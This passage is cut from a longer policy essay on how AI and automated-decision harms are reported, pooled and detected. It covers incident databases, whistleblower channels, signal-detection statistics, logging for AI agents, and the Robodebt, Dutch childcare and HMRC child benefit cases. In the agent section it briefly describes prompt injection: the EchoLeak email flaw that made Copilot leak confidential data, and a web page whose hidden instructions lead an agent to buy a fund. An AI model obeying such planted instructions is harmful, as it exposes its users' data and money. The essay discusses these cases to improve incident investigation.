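The same event can therefore count in one database and not in another. If the official in case B told a newspaper about the false match, the AI Incident Database could list it as a near harm, but it would not meet the OECD's definition of an incident because the family kept its money.

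All three depend heavily on publicity. A chatbot that insults a customer may make the news the same day, while the applicant in case A gets a standard rejection and has nothing newsworthy to report. The AI Incident Database publishes a leaderboard to encourage submissions, which should improve its coverage but also makes its contents depend more on the interests of its most active contributors. Wei and Heim report that most of the top contributors come from civil society.

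Gupta and colleagues searched several public databases in December 2024 and found that they lacked a number of algorithmic trading incidents, including some that news sites or regulators had reported. They also criticise the databases for omitting the fall in Japanese and US share prices on 5 August 2024, but a database editor could reasonably leave it out, because the International Monetary Fund official they cite said only that AI-driven trading may have influenced the fall.

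The databases are most useful for showing that a type of failure can happen. An employer choosing a CV-screening tool could search them for earlier cases of bias and ask the vendor about each one. They are much less useful for establishing causes, because their entries often lack technical details, which companies have little reason to add. Eight of the nine industries that Wei and Heim studied have reporting schemes that go beyond independent databases.

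### Employees who report their own company

An engineer may know about a fault that no user or journalist has noticed. In the United States, ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that many of the risks that worry AI researchers are not illegal. They give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. As of August 2026, specific federal protection for AI workers was still a proposal.

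California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but late amendments narrowed this group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovered such a risk might not qualify. In September 2026, New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wished (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026), though anonymity stops protecting them if their employer works out who knew about the practices.

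A recent dispute at OpenAI shows why staff might hesitate to report incidents. The company dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, saying that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers deny dealing with outsiders more than their jobs required. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) reports that one of them had been a contact for an independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face breach. Turner, Scorah and Koch campaign for whistleblowers, and their evidence does not settle who is right. Whichever side is right, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious about talking to outsiders.

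The EU went further in November 2025, when the Commission's AI Office opened a channel for employees, contractors, shareholders and others with a professional connection to certain AI companies (Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. A secure inbox lets the office ask them questions and lets them follow the progress of their report, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Anonymous schemes commonly lack a way for investigators to go back to the reporter for more information, which the inbox provides.

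The EU's Whistleblowing Directive has protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act only since 2 August 2026, after the channel opened. The Future of Life Institute warns that some member states may be slow to apply it. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that people who reported before 2 August may have been protected if the conduct also broke another EU law that the directive covers.

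The AI Office also takes complaints from the public, but not anonymously. According to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, the office will tell people if their complaint falls outside its remit and, with their consent, may refer it to a national authority. The form does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers under Articles 53 to 55, although the employee channel covers those providers. An authority can therefore treat insiders and the public differently. But both channels lead to an enforcer, so neither protects an engineer who made an honest mistake the way ASRS protects a pilot.

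An engineer at the vendor in case A might not be able to use the employee channel. It covers providers of general-purpose models and of systems that the AI Office supervises, and many CV-screening companies are neither. The engineer would then have to find the right national authority. Until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, the engineer would also do better to report a breach of data protection law than a breach of the AI Act, because the Whistleblowing Directive already covers data protection law.

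## Combining reports to detect a shared cause

If no engineer at the vendor in case A reports the fault, the rejected applicants' complaints may still reveal it, but only if somebody looks at them together. Each body that receives some of them may see too few to notice anything unusual.

### How division hides a fault

Suppose that nine regulators each normally receive four complaints a month about unfair automated rejections. A faulty tool then adds two a month at each regulator. The increase from four to six would hardly alarm any one regulator, because the counts normally vary from month to month.

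Statisticians often describe such variation with the Poisson distribution, which applies when events happen independently at a steady average rate. Its standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one month's count and the average, is the square root of the average. If a regulator expects four complaints a month, the standard deviation is two, so a month with six complaints is one standard deviation above the average. Chance alone would produce six or more complaints in about one month in five.

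If the nine regulators add their counts together, they expect 36 complaints and receive 54. The standard deviation of the total is √36, or six, so the 18 extra complaints are a rise of three standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a total that high in about three months in a thousand.

The same calculation works for any number of bodies. If k regulators each expect m complaints and a fault adds d more to each, one regulator's count rises by d/√m standard deviations. The pooled count rises by kd/√(km), which is √k times as much. If the extra complaints are spread evenly among nine regulators, the signal at each is therefore one third as strong as in the pooled count. Among the 200 employers in case A, it is about one fourteenth as strong.

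A regulator working alone can make up for this by waiting. Over n months it expects 4n complaints and receives 2n extra, a rise of 2n/√(4n), or √n, standard deviations. It needs nine months to reach the three standard deviations that pooled complaints reach in one. By then the tool would have caused 162 extra complaints across the nine regulators instead of 18.

Pooling can also hide a fault. If only banks use the tool, all 18 extra complaints may go to the financial regulator. Its count then rises from four to 22, an increase of nine standard deviations, but the pooled count still rises by only three standard deviations. With six extra complaints instead of 18, the financial regulator's count would rise by three standard deviations and the pooled count by only one, an increase nobody would notice.

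Analysts therefore need both the total and the separate counts. Experience with drugs supports this. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), analysing large international databases by subgroup, such as country or age group, detects more genuine side effects with fewer false alarms than analysing all the reports together. Small databases may not benefit, because each subgroup contains too few reports.

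Checking more counts also produces more false alarms. If the nine regulators each tracked 100 kinds of complaint and expected four of each a month, about seven of the 900 counts would be at least three standard deviations above expectation each month by chance. The 100 pooled counts would produce a false alarm only about once every three months. Real complaints would probably produce more false alarms than these estimates, because they often come in clusters and so vary more than the Poisson distribution used here assumes.

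### Comparing one tool with the others

The calculation so far requires regulators to know how many complaints to expect, which is difficult with a new tool that more employers adopt each month. A method from drug safety avoids this problem by comparing proportions. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed it in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, using Yellow Card, the British database of suspected side effects. Regulators might use it to compare complaints about an AI tool, X, with complaints about all other tools.

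| | Complaints about false matches | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool X | a = 30 | b = 170 | 200 |
| All other tools | c = 60 | d = 1,940 | 2,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio is [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)], where a is the number of complaints about false matches by tool X, b is the number of other complaints about tool X, and c and d are the same counts for all other tools. False matches account for 30 of the 200 complaints about tool X, or 15%, and 60 of the 2,000 about other tools, or 3%, so the ratio is 5. If tool X were no more prone to false matches than the others, relative to its other faults, the ratio would be about 1.

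Evans and colleagues treated a result as a signal if there were at least three cases, the ratio was at least 2 and chi-squared was at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the numbers in the table are from what one would expect if the tool and the type of complaint were unrelated. In this example it is about 67. Drug researchers still use these thresholds. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of antibiotics, applies all three and also corrects for the false alarms that come from testing many combinations at once.

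The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006) gives an alternative threshold of at least three cases and a 95% confidence interval whose lower end is at least 1. For tool X, the interval runs from 3.3 to 7.6. With only 20 complaints about the tool, three of them about false matches, the ratio would still be 5, but the interval would run from 1.7 to 14.6. The agency's 2017 guideline favours using the lower end of the interval because it allows for the uncertainty of small numbers. There is no universally correct threshold. A low one gives staff too many false signals to investigate, and a high one delays or prevents the discovery of real problems.

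### Why a signal is not proof

Evans and colleagues tried their method on 15 newly marketed drugs and found 481 signals. Of these, 70% were side effects doctors already knew about, 13% were probably due to the patients' illnesses, and the other 17% needed further evaluation.

Tool X's high ratio could have an equally innocent explanation if its job is to match records, which most of the other tools don't do. Suppose 300 of the 2,000 complaints about other tools concern record-matching tools, and 45 of those 300 are about false matches. That is 15%, the same share as for tool X, so the ratio falls to 1 when the analyst compares tool X only with tools that do the same job. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* explored this approach by comparing drugs within the same therapeutic area.

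The comparison group can also conceal a real fault, an effect the European Medicines Agency calls masking. Suppose people file 800 complaints about another tool, Y, and 400 of them are about false matches. Adding these complaints to the comparison group raises its share of false-match complaints from 3% to 16%, so the ratio for tool X drops below 1 even though tool X has not improved. Something similar could happen if several vendors built their tools on the same faulty general-purpose model, because the analyst would be comparing one faulty tool with others that had the same fault.

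The ratio also cannot detect a tool that is worse in every respect. If tool X received ten times as many complaints of every kind, the proportions would stay the same, so analysts need to watch the total number of complaints about each tool as well.

A signal gives a regulator a reason to investigate a particular tool. In case A, the regulator could run the same CVs through the tool with and without a gap for childcare and compare the scores. This test would give much better evidence than any number of complaints, but a regulator can't test every tool on the market for every possible fault.

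The best evidence that this kind of screening gives early warning comes from the European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010), which applied the ratio to old reports in the agency's database. Between September 2003 and March 2007, the official information for 191 medicines gained 405 medically important side effects. The ratio would have flagged 54% of them an average of almost two and a half years before the usual methods did. It flagged another 20% later than the usual methods and did not flag 27% during the study. Staff would have had to assess about seven signals for each one that gave early warning. The study concluded that regulators should use the ratio to supplement their other methods.

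### What each report has to record

A report of a drug's side effect names the drug and describes the reaction in a standard vocabulary, but complaints about AI often neither name the system nor describe the harm in standard terms. A shared database like Consumer Sentinel, which pools reports from many American agencies, can reveal a common cause only if the reports contain enough detail to group them.

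| Field | What it is for | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Grouping complaints about one company's products | The deployer |
| System and version | Finding out whether an update introduced the fault | The provider, and perhaps the deployer |
| Deployer | Telling a faulty tool from one organisation's misuse of it | Usually the complainant |
| Use | Comparing tools that do the same job | The deployer |
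| Harm | Grouping similar complaints | The complainant |
| Date of the event | Matching the event to a version | The complainant or the deployer |
| Link between duplicates | Counting each event once | The body that receives the complaint |

The applicant in case A probably cannot name the provider, the system or the version, because the rejection letter comes from the employer, which has no particular reason to mention its software supplier. The applicant may not even know who the deployer is if a recruitment agency ran the tool for an employer that the letter doesn't name. The saver in case C knows which company runs the chatbot, but perhaps not which version of the model gave the advice, since the company can replace the model without changing the product's name.

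The employer knows its supplier from the contract, and the supplier can work out the version from the date. A regulator that receives a complaint could therefore routinely ask the employer for both. A short code on every automated decision, identifying the system and version, would be simpler still. The applicant could copy the code into a complaint without knowing what it meant, and nine regulators could group their complaints by it. Some chatbots already have such a code. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) explains that users who report a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which lets the company find the relevant records.

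Neither the employer nor the applicant is likely to know whether the vendor built the tool on another company's model. Researchers often leave this information out too. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, links each one to the system's provider and deployer but not to the supplier of a component such as a general-purpose model. Adding the suppliers did not change the study's results, but the study examined whether companies had disclosed the relevant risks to investors. The supplier may be the most important field for anyone looking for a fault that several products share.

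Sidhu and colleagues propose a template for incident reports that includes most of these fields. The body that receives the first report gives it an ID, and later reports about the same incident quote that ID. Reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, so they can file early without claiming certainty. The template also has separate entries for affected users and non-users, which matters in case A, where the employer is the user and the person harmed is not. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's draft form covers only users, while the OECD's covers a wider range of people.

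The existing forms also have different questions about the system. The Commission asks for a registration number and software version, while the OECD focuses more on how people were using the system and how much it did on its own. The Commission's form has an "end date" field but doesn't define the term. If the vendor in case A corrects its tool in May, one employer may enter that date while another leaves the field blank because the rejected applicants still have no redress. Public databases are no easier to combine. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared the fields in AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database and found that the two are structured differently.

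Even with identical forms, staff could describe the same harm differently. The ICO might record the applicant's complaint as "inaccurate data", an equality body as "discrimination" and an employment regulator as "unfair rejection". An analyst who counted each label separately would again have three weak signals instead of one strong one. Each regulator could keep its own labels and add one from a shared list. Agreeing on that list will take time. The AI Incident Database offers several classification systems but has not applied any of them to all its entries.

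Linking duplicate reports matters because people often complain to more than one body. If six applicants each wrote to three regulators, the pooled count would rise by 18, just as it did when the faulty tool harmed 18 people. A shared reference number would prevent this without requiring the regulators to exchange names. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the subject, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

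### Extra records for AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks itself, using tools such as a web browser or somebody's email account. Suppose that the saver in case C had let an agent choose and buy the investment, and that it bought the wrong fund. Ezell and colleagues distinguish three kinds of cause that investigators should consider. System factors come from the agent's design and training. Contextual factors come from the task and the agent's surroundings, such as a web page with hidden instructions to buy a particular fund. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, such as misreading a fee of 5% as 0.5%. (Ezell and colleagues stress that the term does not imply that an agent thinks like a person.)

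Two savers could therefore lose the same amount in the same fund for different reasons. An analyst who grouped their complaints by harm alone might look for one fault when there were two. An investigator needs the agent's activity log to tell the faults apart. The log records the instructions and web pages the agent received, the reasoning it wrote out, the actions it took and what each tool returned.

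The EchoLeak security flaw shows how little outsiders can establish without such records. An email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential information without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, but public information does not show whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from its user's, or distinguished them and followed them anyway. The two failures might need different repairs. Even a full log might not settle the question, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its decision.

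Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report include the exact model and system version, the tools the agent could use, and any parts of the log that aren't sensitive. The company should keep the rest, including a record of changes to the system, and make it available to investigators on request. This seems a sensible compromise, since a complete log may contain people's emails and bank details.

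Companies may delete the logs before anyone asks for them. Anthropic's default in 2025 was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it. If a British bank's agent ran on a model with 30-day retention and the bank kept no copy, the log could disappear during the eight weeks the bank has to answer a complaint, before the ombudsman saw the case. Companies could prevent this by saving the relevant log as soon as they receive a complaint. Ezell and colleagues also suggest keeping logs for longer when agents do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions.

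### Errors that pooling does not remove

Most harms are never reported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the side effects researchers found through careful searches with those reported to official systems. In the median study, 94% went unreported. The median was still 85% for specific serious reactions to specific drugs. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, but Mengesha and colleagues cite American surveys in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a public body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints.

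Under-reporting weakens a signal much as dividing reports among regulators does. If only 6% of events lead to a report, both the normal count and the extra reports shrink to 6% of their full size, and the rise, measured in standard deviations, shrinks to √0.06, or about a quarter, of its full size. Pooling reports from nine regulators makes the signal three times stronger, which would not quite make up for that loss.

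If the rate of under-reporting is steady, counts are too low but trends are still accurate. Changes in the rate are more misleading, because reports can double even though the tool is no more harmful than before. Raw counts also understate faults that mostly affect people who seldom complain, such as those in financial difficulty.

Publicity can raise the reporting rate suddenly, and pooling makes the effect look more significant. If a television programme about unfair recruitment software prompts two extra complaints at each of the nine regulators, the pooled count rises by three standard deviations, just as it does with a real fault. The proportional reporting ratio is less sensitive to general publicity about a tool, which tends to increase complaints of every kind, but it does not correct for a news story about one fault. In that case the analyst could check when the reported events happened.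 If most of the new complaints describe rejections from before the programme, viewers may be reporting old problems.

Complaints that people produce in bulk, whether with AI or with a template, cause a similar problem. Suppose a claims company sends 100 copies of a letter about false matches by tool X. The tool now has 300 complaints, 130 of them about false matches, and the ratio rises from 5 to more than 14. The analyst can keep the letters and calculate the ratio with and without them. Here the ratio is at least 5 either way, so the regulator has reason to investigate the tool, regardless of its opinion of the claims company.

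### Separating harm from use

Even a perfect count of harms would not show whether a system was becoming more dangerous, because more people might be using it. *Whose Risks Count?* linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, which owns Google. But ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users in December 2025, according to Mengesha and colleagues, so many incidents would be likely even if very few conversations caused harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) therefore treats counts as a noisy signal of how a type of incident is developing, not as a direct measure of harm.

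Mengesha and colleagues' classification framework estimates the amount of use, which they call exposure, separately from the harm per unit of exposure. An analyst starts with a precise question that states who is at risk, what exposes them to it, which harm to count and over what period. In case A the question might be how many applicants with a childcare gap the tool wrongly rejects each year, among all those whose CVs it scores. The analyst then compares two periods and puts the result in one of five categories:

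- escalating, if harm per exposure rises and exposure does not fall
- mitigating, if exposure rises but harm per exposure does not
- concentrating, if exposure falls but harm per exposure does not
- receding, if harm per exposure falls and exposure does not rise
- unclassifiable, if the evidence is too weak to tell.

Reported crashes of self-driving cars in the United States that involved injury or property damage almost doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But the rate fell from 9.4 crashes per million miles to 5.4, because the estimated distance the cars drove rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as mitigating. The crash figures come from compulsory reports, but the distance for 2025 is extrapolated largely from one company, Waymo.

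The framework's main example is less certain. It counts conversations in which American users turn to a chatbot about suicide or self-harm and the chatbot encourages them or fails to discourage them. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that these harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while all conversations in which users sought such support rose from 4 million to 12 million. The harmful share therefore fell from 60% to about a third. The framework counts this as mitigating too, although the number of harmful conversations rose by 1.6 million. The estimates assume that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's, because OpenAI had published figures and Google, for example, had not. Allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, Mengesha and colleagues give the mitigating category a weight of only 59%.

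The framework is better suited to tracking a known harm than to finding an unknown one. It compares whole periods, so it can miss a fault that appears in March and disappears in June. Someone must also have already thought of the harm to ask the question. Regulators would still need pooled complaints and a method like the proportional reporting ratio to discover that a CV tool was scoring applicants lower for childcare gaps. They could then use the framework to check whether the problem was getting worse.

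For many harms, figures on use do not exist. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify wrongful arrests caused by mistaken facial recognition. Data from the AI Incident Database suggested six in 2022 and between 15 and 71 in 2024, but such arrests usually become public only if someone sues or a journalist finds out. Nobody systematically counts how many searches state and local police run, and the most recent survey of which cities use the technology dates from 2020. Police forces could fill part of this gap by publishing the number of searches they run each year, and the vendor in case A could publish the number of CVs its tool scores.

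## Automated systems that kept failing after people complained

Pooled complaints can show that a system is probably harming people, but somebody still has to stop the system and repay those people. Governments in Australia, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom each used automated checks to look for people claiming too much in benefits, and each took money from thousands who were entitled to it. The Australian and Dutch governments kept doing this for years after people first complained. The British tax authority paused its checks after about three months.

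| | Robodebt (Australia) | Childcare benefits (Netherlands) | Child benefit (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What picked people out? | A fixed formula | Investigations of whole childcare agencies, and a statistical model | A fixed rule about absences, then decisions by staff |
| When did people start to complain? | By 2016 | 2014 | August 2025 |
| What did an ombudsman find? | The system was lawful (April 2017) | Families deserved an apology and compensation (August 2017) | No published finding |
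| When did it stop? | November 2019 | In stages, in 2019 and 2020 | October 2025, with a gentler version from March 2026 |
| Who was due money? | Almost 400,000 people | More than 40,000 recognised victims by 2025 | About 14,400 claimants |

### Robodebt

Robodebt looked for people who had earned more than they told the benefits agency. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme, explains the method. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to show that they had not under-reported. Those who could not do so received a demand for repayment.

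Suppose somebody earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. The system would divide the A$26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights and wrongly record A$1,000 of unreported income for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. This method used only division, with no statistical model, and was bound to fail often because people tend to claim benefits when their income is uneven.

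The scheme started as a pilot in 2015 and then expanded. By the end of 2016, people were complaining publicly about false debts, and critics were asking whether averaging was legal. The agency paused the system in January 2017 to make improvements. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal bodies, investigated without waiting for a particular complaint to be resolved, and reported in April that the system complied with the law. The agency then restarted it.

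The ombudsman could see the pattern of complaints but not all the legal advice. In 2014, government lawyers had advised that averaging might be inconsistent with social security law. The Commission found that a senior official intentionally misled the ombudsman during the investigation, although it lacked enough admissible evidence for a prosecution. The acting ombudsman, Richard Glenn, had doubts anyway. His draft report raised the question of legality, but the final version left it out. He later said he should have referred the department to a tribunal, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023).

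A royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, concluded that the ombudsman's investigation "did more harm than good", as The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* reports. Supporters of the robodebt scheme could point to the investigation whenever somebody objected.

Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled five times in 2017 that such debts were unlawful. But The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that this level of the tribunal sat in private and did not publish its decisions. Each ruling helped one person, and others with the same kind of debt could not cite it. In September, Carney learned that the government would not renew his appointment. The royal commission did not find enough evidence to conclude that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny.

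According to the Australian Government's response to the royal commission, most of the people the scheme targeted came into it after early 2017, and there were 681,292 reviews under the later version alone. Two women then took the government to the Federal Court. After the first woman sued, the agency recalculated her debt as zero, which left the legal question open. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior lawyer, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The government stopped relying on averages alone that November, and a few days later it accepted in the second woman's case that her debt was unlawful.

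In 2020 the government promised refunds. It had recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and can reclaim it later. For years it read the law as requiring parents to repay the whole benefit if they could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. A parent who had received €10,000 and was €200 short on their share could owe the entire €10,000.

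Staff found families to investigate in two ways. From 2013, a team investigated childcare agencies it suspected of organising fraud, and often treated all the parents who used an agency as suspects. Separately, a statistical model trained on past cases gave applications a risk score, and staff checked those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant was Dutch. The staff did not see why an application had scored highly.

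In 2014 the tax authority stopped payments to more than 200 families who used one agency in Eindhoven. The families objected to the tax authority, appealed to the courts and complained to the National Ombudsman. A court hearing one family's appeal saw only that family's papers. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, heard many appeals and could see how severe the repayments were, but until October 2019 it accepted that the law did not allow smaller ones.

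In August 2017 the ombudsman published a report on 232 of these families. It found that the tax authority had stopped the benefit before looking at each family's circumstances, had not made clear which documents were missing, and had taken far too long to handle objections. The ombudsman recommended an apology and compensation, but he could not order either. The families received no compensation until an advisory committee recommended it in November 2019.

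The ombudsman's report covered how officials had treated these families, not the model. The Dutch data protection authority reported in July 2020 that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary inquiry that December called the affair an unprecedented injustice and blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021. It had promised each recognised victim at least €30,000, and by 2025 roughly 70,000 people had applied.

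The algorithm was only part of what went wrong in the affair. The Eindhoven families came under suspicion because of the agency they used. Their debts were so large because of how officials and judges interpreted the law, so some parents would have ended up in ruinous debt even if the model had been perfectly fair.

### Child benefit and travel data in the UK

People who move abroad usually lose their right to child benefit, but many do not tell the tax authority, HMRC. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find them. The Home Office compared claimants' names with airline passenger data and listed those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The data included flights that people never took and missed journeys home across the Irish border. It also left out ferries and trains, so somebody who flew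 out and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned.

HMRC knew of these limitations. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records and dropped cases where the claimant still had a job in the UK. Of the 3,656 enquiries they opened, 61% found that the claimant was no longer eligible, a higher rate than HMRC's other child benefit checks achieved.

The average hid a serious problem in Northern Ireland, where many families fly home through Dublin. The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate* reports that the pilot flagged 129 families in Northern Ireland, of whom only 28 had left. The 129 families made up just a few per cent of the pilot, so their results barely affected the average. HMRC had not told Advice NI, a charity it funds to advise claimants, about the scheme. The charity says it would have warned of the risk.

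HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025 and made it worse in three ways. It moved the check of payroll records to the end of the process because it had to use temporary staff who lacked the experience to do it. For travel to most European countries, it sent people a 73-question form. The Home Office also searched five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC had not planned and did not notice at first. HMRC stopped each claimant's payments immediately, then asked for proof that they lived in the UK. Mark Toal, a nurse in Belfast, received a letter dated 10 October 2025 about a family holiday in 2022, according to The Irish Times' *Northern Irish parents have child support payments frozen in error* (2025).

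Claimants made 132 calls to HMRC about the scheme in the week of 15 September and 1,131 two weeks later. Calls rose from 4% of open enquiries to 13%, so the growth of the scheme does not explain the whole increase. Yet HMRC saw no rise in complaints about child benefit. A parent who rings to say that payments have stopped by mistake and should restart is complaining, in any ordinary sense, but HMRC seems to have counted such calls separately.

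HMRC realised around mid-October that something was wrong, but in the week of 20 October it opened 5,240 enquiries, more than in any other week. It stopped opening new ones at the end of the month, after press reports and questions from MPs.

Other bodies could each see part of the problem. The MP Dáire Hughes was representing 14 families, according to the BBC's *'Flawed' HMRC system stops hundreds of child benefit payments*. A government board had approved the data sharing, but its remit did not cover how HMRC treated the people on the list. The ICO's observer on that board asked about the scheme in October 2025 because of a news article, a minister told Parliament (Simons, 2026, in *Home Office and Revenue and Customs*). The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman could have considered a complaint only after the family had been through all the earlier stages.

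HMRC then ran a simpler payroll check on every open case and restored 5,327 people's payments by mid-November without asking them to prove anything. It backdated the payments of everyone it found eligible. By April 2026 it had also paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. HMRC cited the low numbers of complaints and compensation payments as evidence about claimants' experience, but a family that had to call three times to get its money back might never think to ask for compensation.

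### Where the 63% comes from

In February 2026, Stephenson, the EHRC's chair, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the share of people who had not permanently left the country was 63%. This matches the figures in *Child Benefit*, a written answer by a Treasury minister, Tomlinson (2025). As of 30 November 2025, HMRC had confirmed that 14,994 of the 23,794 claimants (63%) were eligible. It had found only 1,019 ineligible, and 7,781 cases were still open.

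HMRC's count of eligible claimants later rose to about 17,000, or 71%, but HMRC then found that it had miscounted. The count included people whose cases HMRC had considered but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). In a letter of 2 September 2026, published by UK Parliament, HMRC's chief executive corrected the November figure to 10,800, or about 45%. By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 claimants as eligible, or 61%, and found 9,300 ineligible.

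The 63% was therefore too high when the minister gave it, but it is close to the final result because HMRC later confirmed more people as eligible. Stephenson's wording is also slightly off, because some people who live abroad remain entitled to the benefit and HMRC let many claimants confirm by phone, without documents, that they were eligible. HMRC may also have wrongly judged some people ineligible. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that appeals overturned about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility. The safest summary is that about six in ten of the people whose payments HMRC stopped were still entitled to them.

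In Northern Ireland the final figure was 744 out of 826, or 90%, so the pilot's warning was, if anything, too mild.

### What carries over to AI

Only the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model, and only for some of its checks. Robodebt's formula and the Home Office's 12-week rule would probably not count as AI under the EU AI Act. HMRC says its staff decided to suspend each payment, so the British safeguards for solely automated decisions may not have applied.

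Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that automated decisions and AI are so closely related that she would give examples of both. She is largely right about complaints, because a person who receives a false debt notice has the same difficulty and complains to the same offices whether a formula or a model produced the notice.

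Faults in a model are harder to find and correct than faults in a formula. Anybody with a year of payslips could show that Robodebt's formula was wrong, and the government could later search its files for debts that relied on averages. A Dutch parent could not have discovered from their own file that the model treated foreigners as riskier. Even with access to the model, it is hard to tell which families staff would have checked without it.

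Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK told the same committee that a statistical system is certain to be wrong about some people, but officials may treat its output as fact. HMRC made that mistake with a simple rule, and its revised scheme now gives claimants a month to reply before it suspends anything. In slightly more than half of the first 650 or so cases HMRC closed under the new process, the claimant turned out to be still eligible. The match remains a poor guide to who has left, but most families who are wrongly matched now have to fill in some paperwork instead of losing income.

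### Why nobody stopped them sooner

HMRC failed to see the pattern in time. It measured how many ineligible claimants it caught and how much money it saved, but had no targets for how it treated eligible claimants. Sometimes reports cannot reach the people who need them. In November 2026 the ICO reprimanded the Home Office over Helios, a separate system for border checks, because inaccurate records could lead officers to wrongly detain travellers. In the system's first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer change the records, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026).

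The Australian ombudsman and the Dutch Council of State both saw the pattern. The ombudsman treated it as something the agency could fix with better administration, while the Council thought the law required it. HMRC nearly made the same error. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports that in mid-November 2025, after apologising, HMRC told the Cabinet Office that the data sharing was working "as expected". HMRC also said that around 64% of cases would prove ineligible, but the true figure was 39%.

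The Dutch ombudsman and Carney both saw the harm and judged it correctly, but neither had the power to end it. Carney could cancel only the debt in the case before him.

Better statistics would have helped HMRC respond sooner, perhaps by several weeks, but they would have done little for Australians in 2017. Newspapers were already reporting the complaints there, and the important question was whether averaging was legal.

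### Investigations on an ombudsman's own initiative

Many ombudsmen can investigate a problem without an individual complaint. The Northern Ireland Public Services Ombudsman used this power to examine how officials decided claims for a disability benefit, and in 2021 found systemic maladministration, partly because officials had not properly used medical and other evidence. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman has no such power. With that power, it could have asked HMRC about Northern Ireland as soon as the pilot's results were known, if someone had brought them to its attention.

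Robodebt shows the limits of this power, which the Australian ombudsman had and used promptly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended a legal duty on departments to help the ombudsman as best they can, a stronger power to obtain information, and a log of what departments tell the ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has since carried out the recommendations on how agencies respond to the ombudsman. But Glenn had doubts even without the missing documents, and a power to obtain information, however strong, does not compel an ombudsman to publish an awkward paragraph.

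### Super-complaints and referrals

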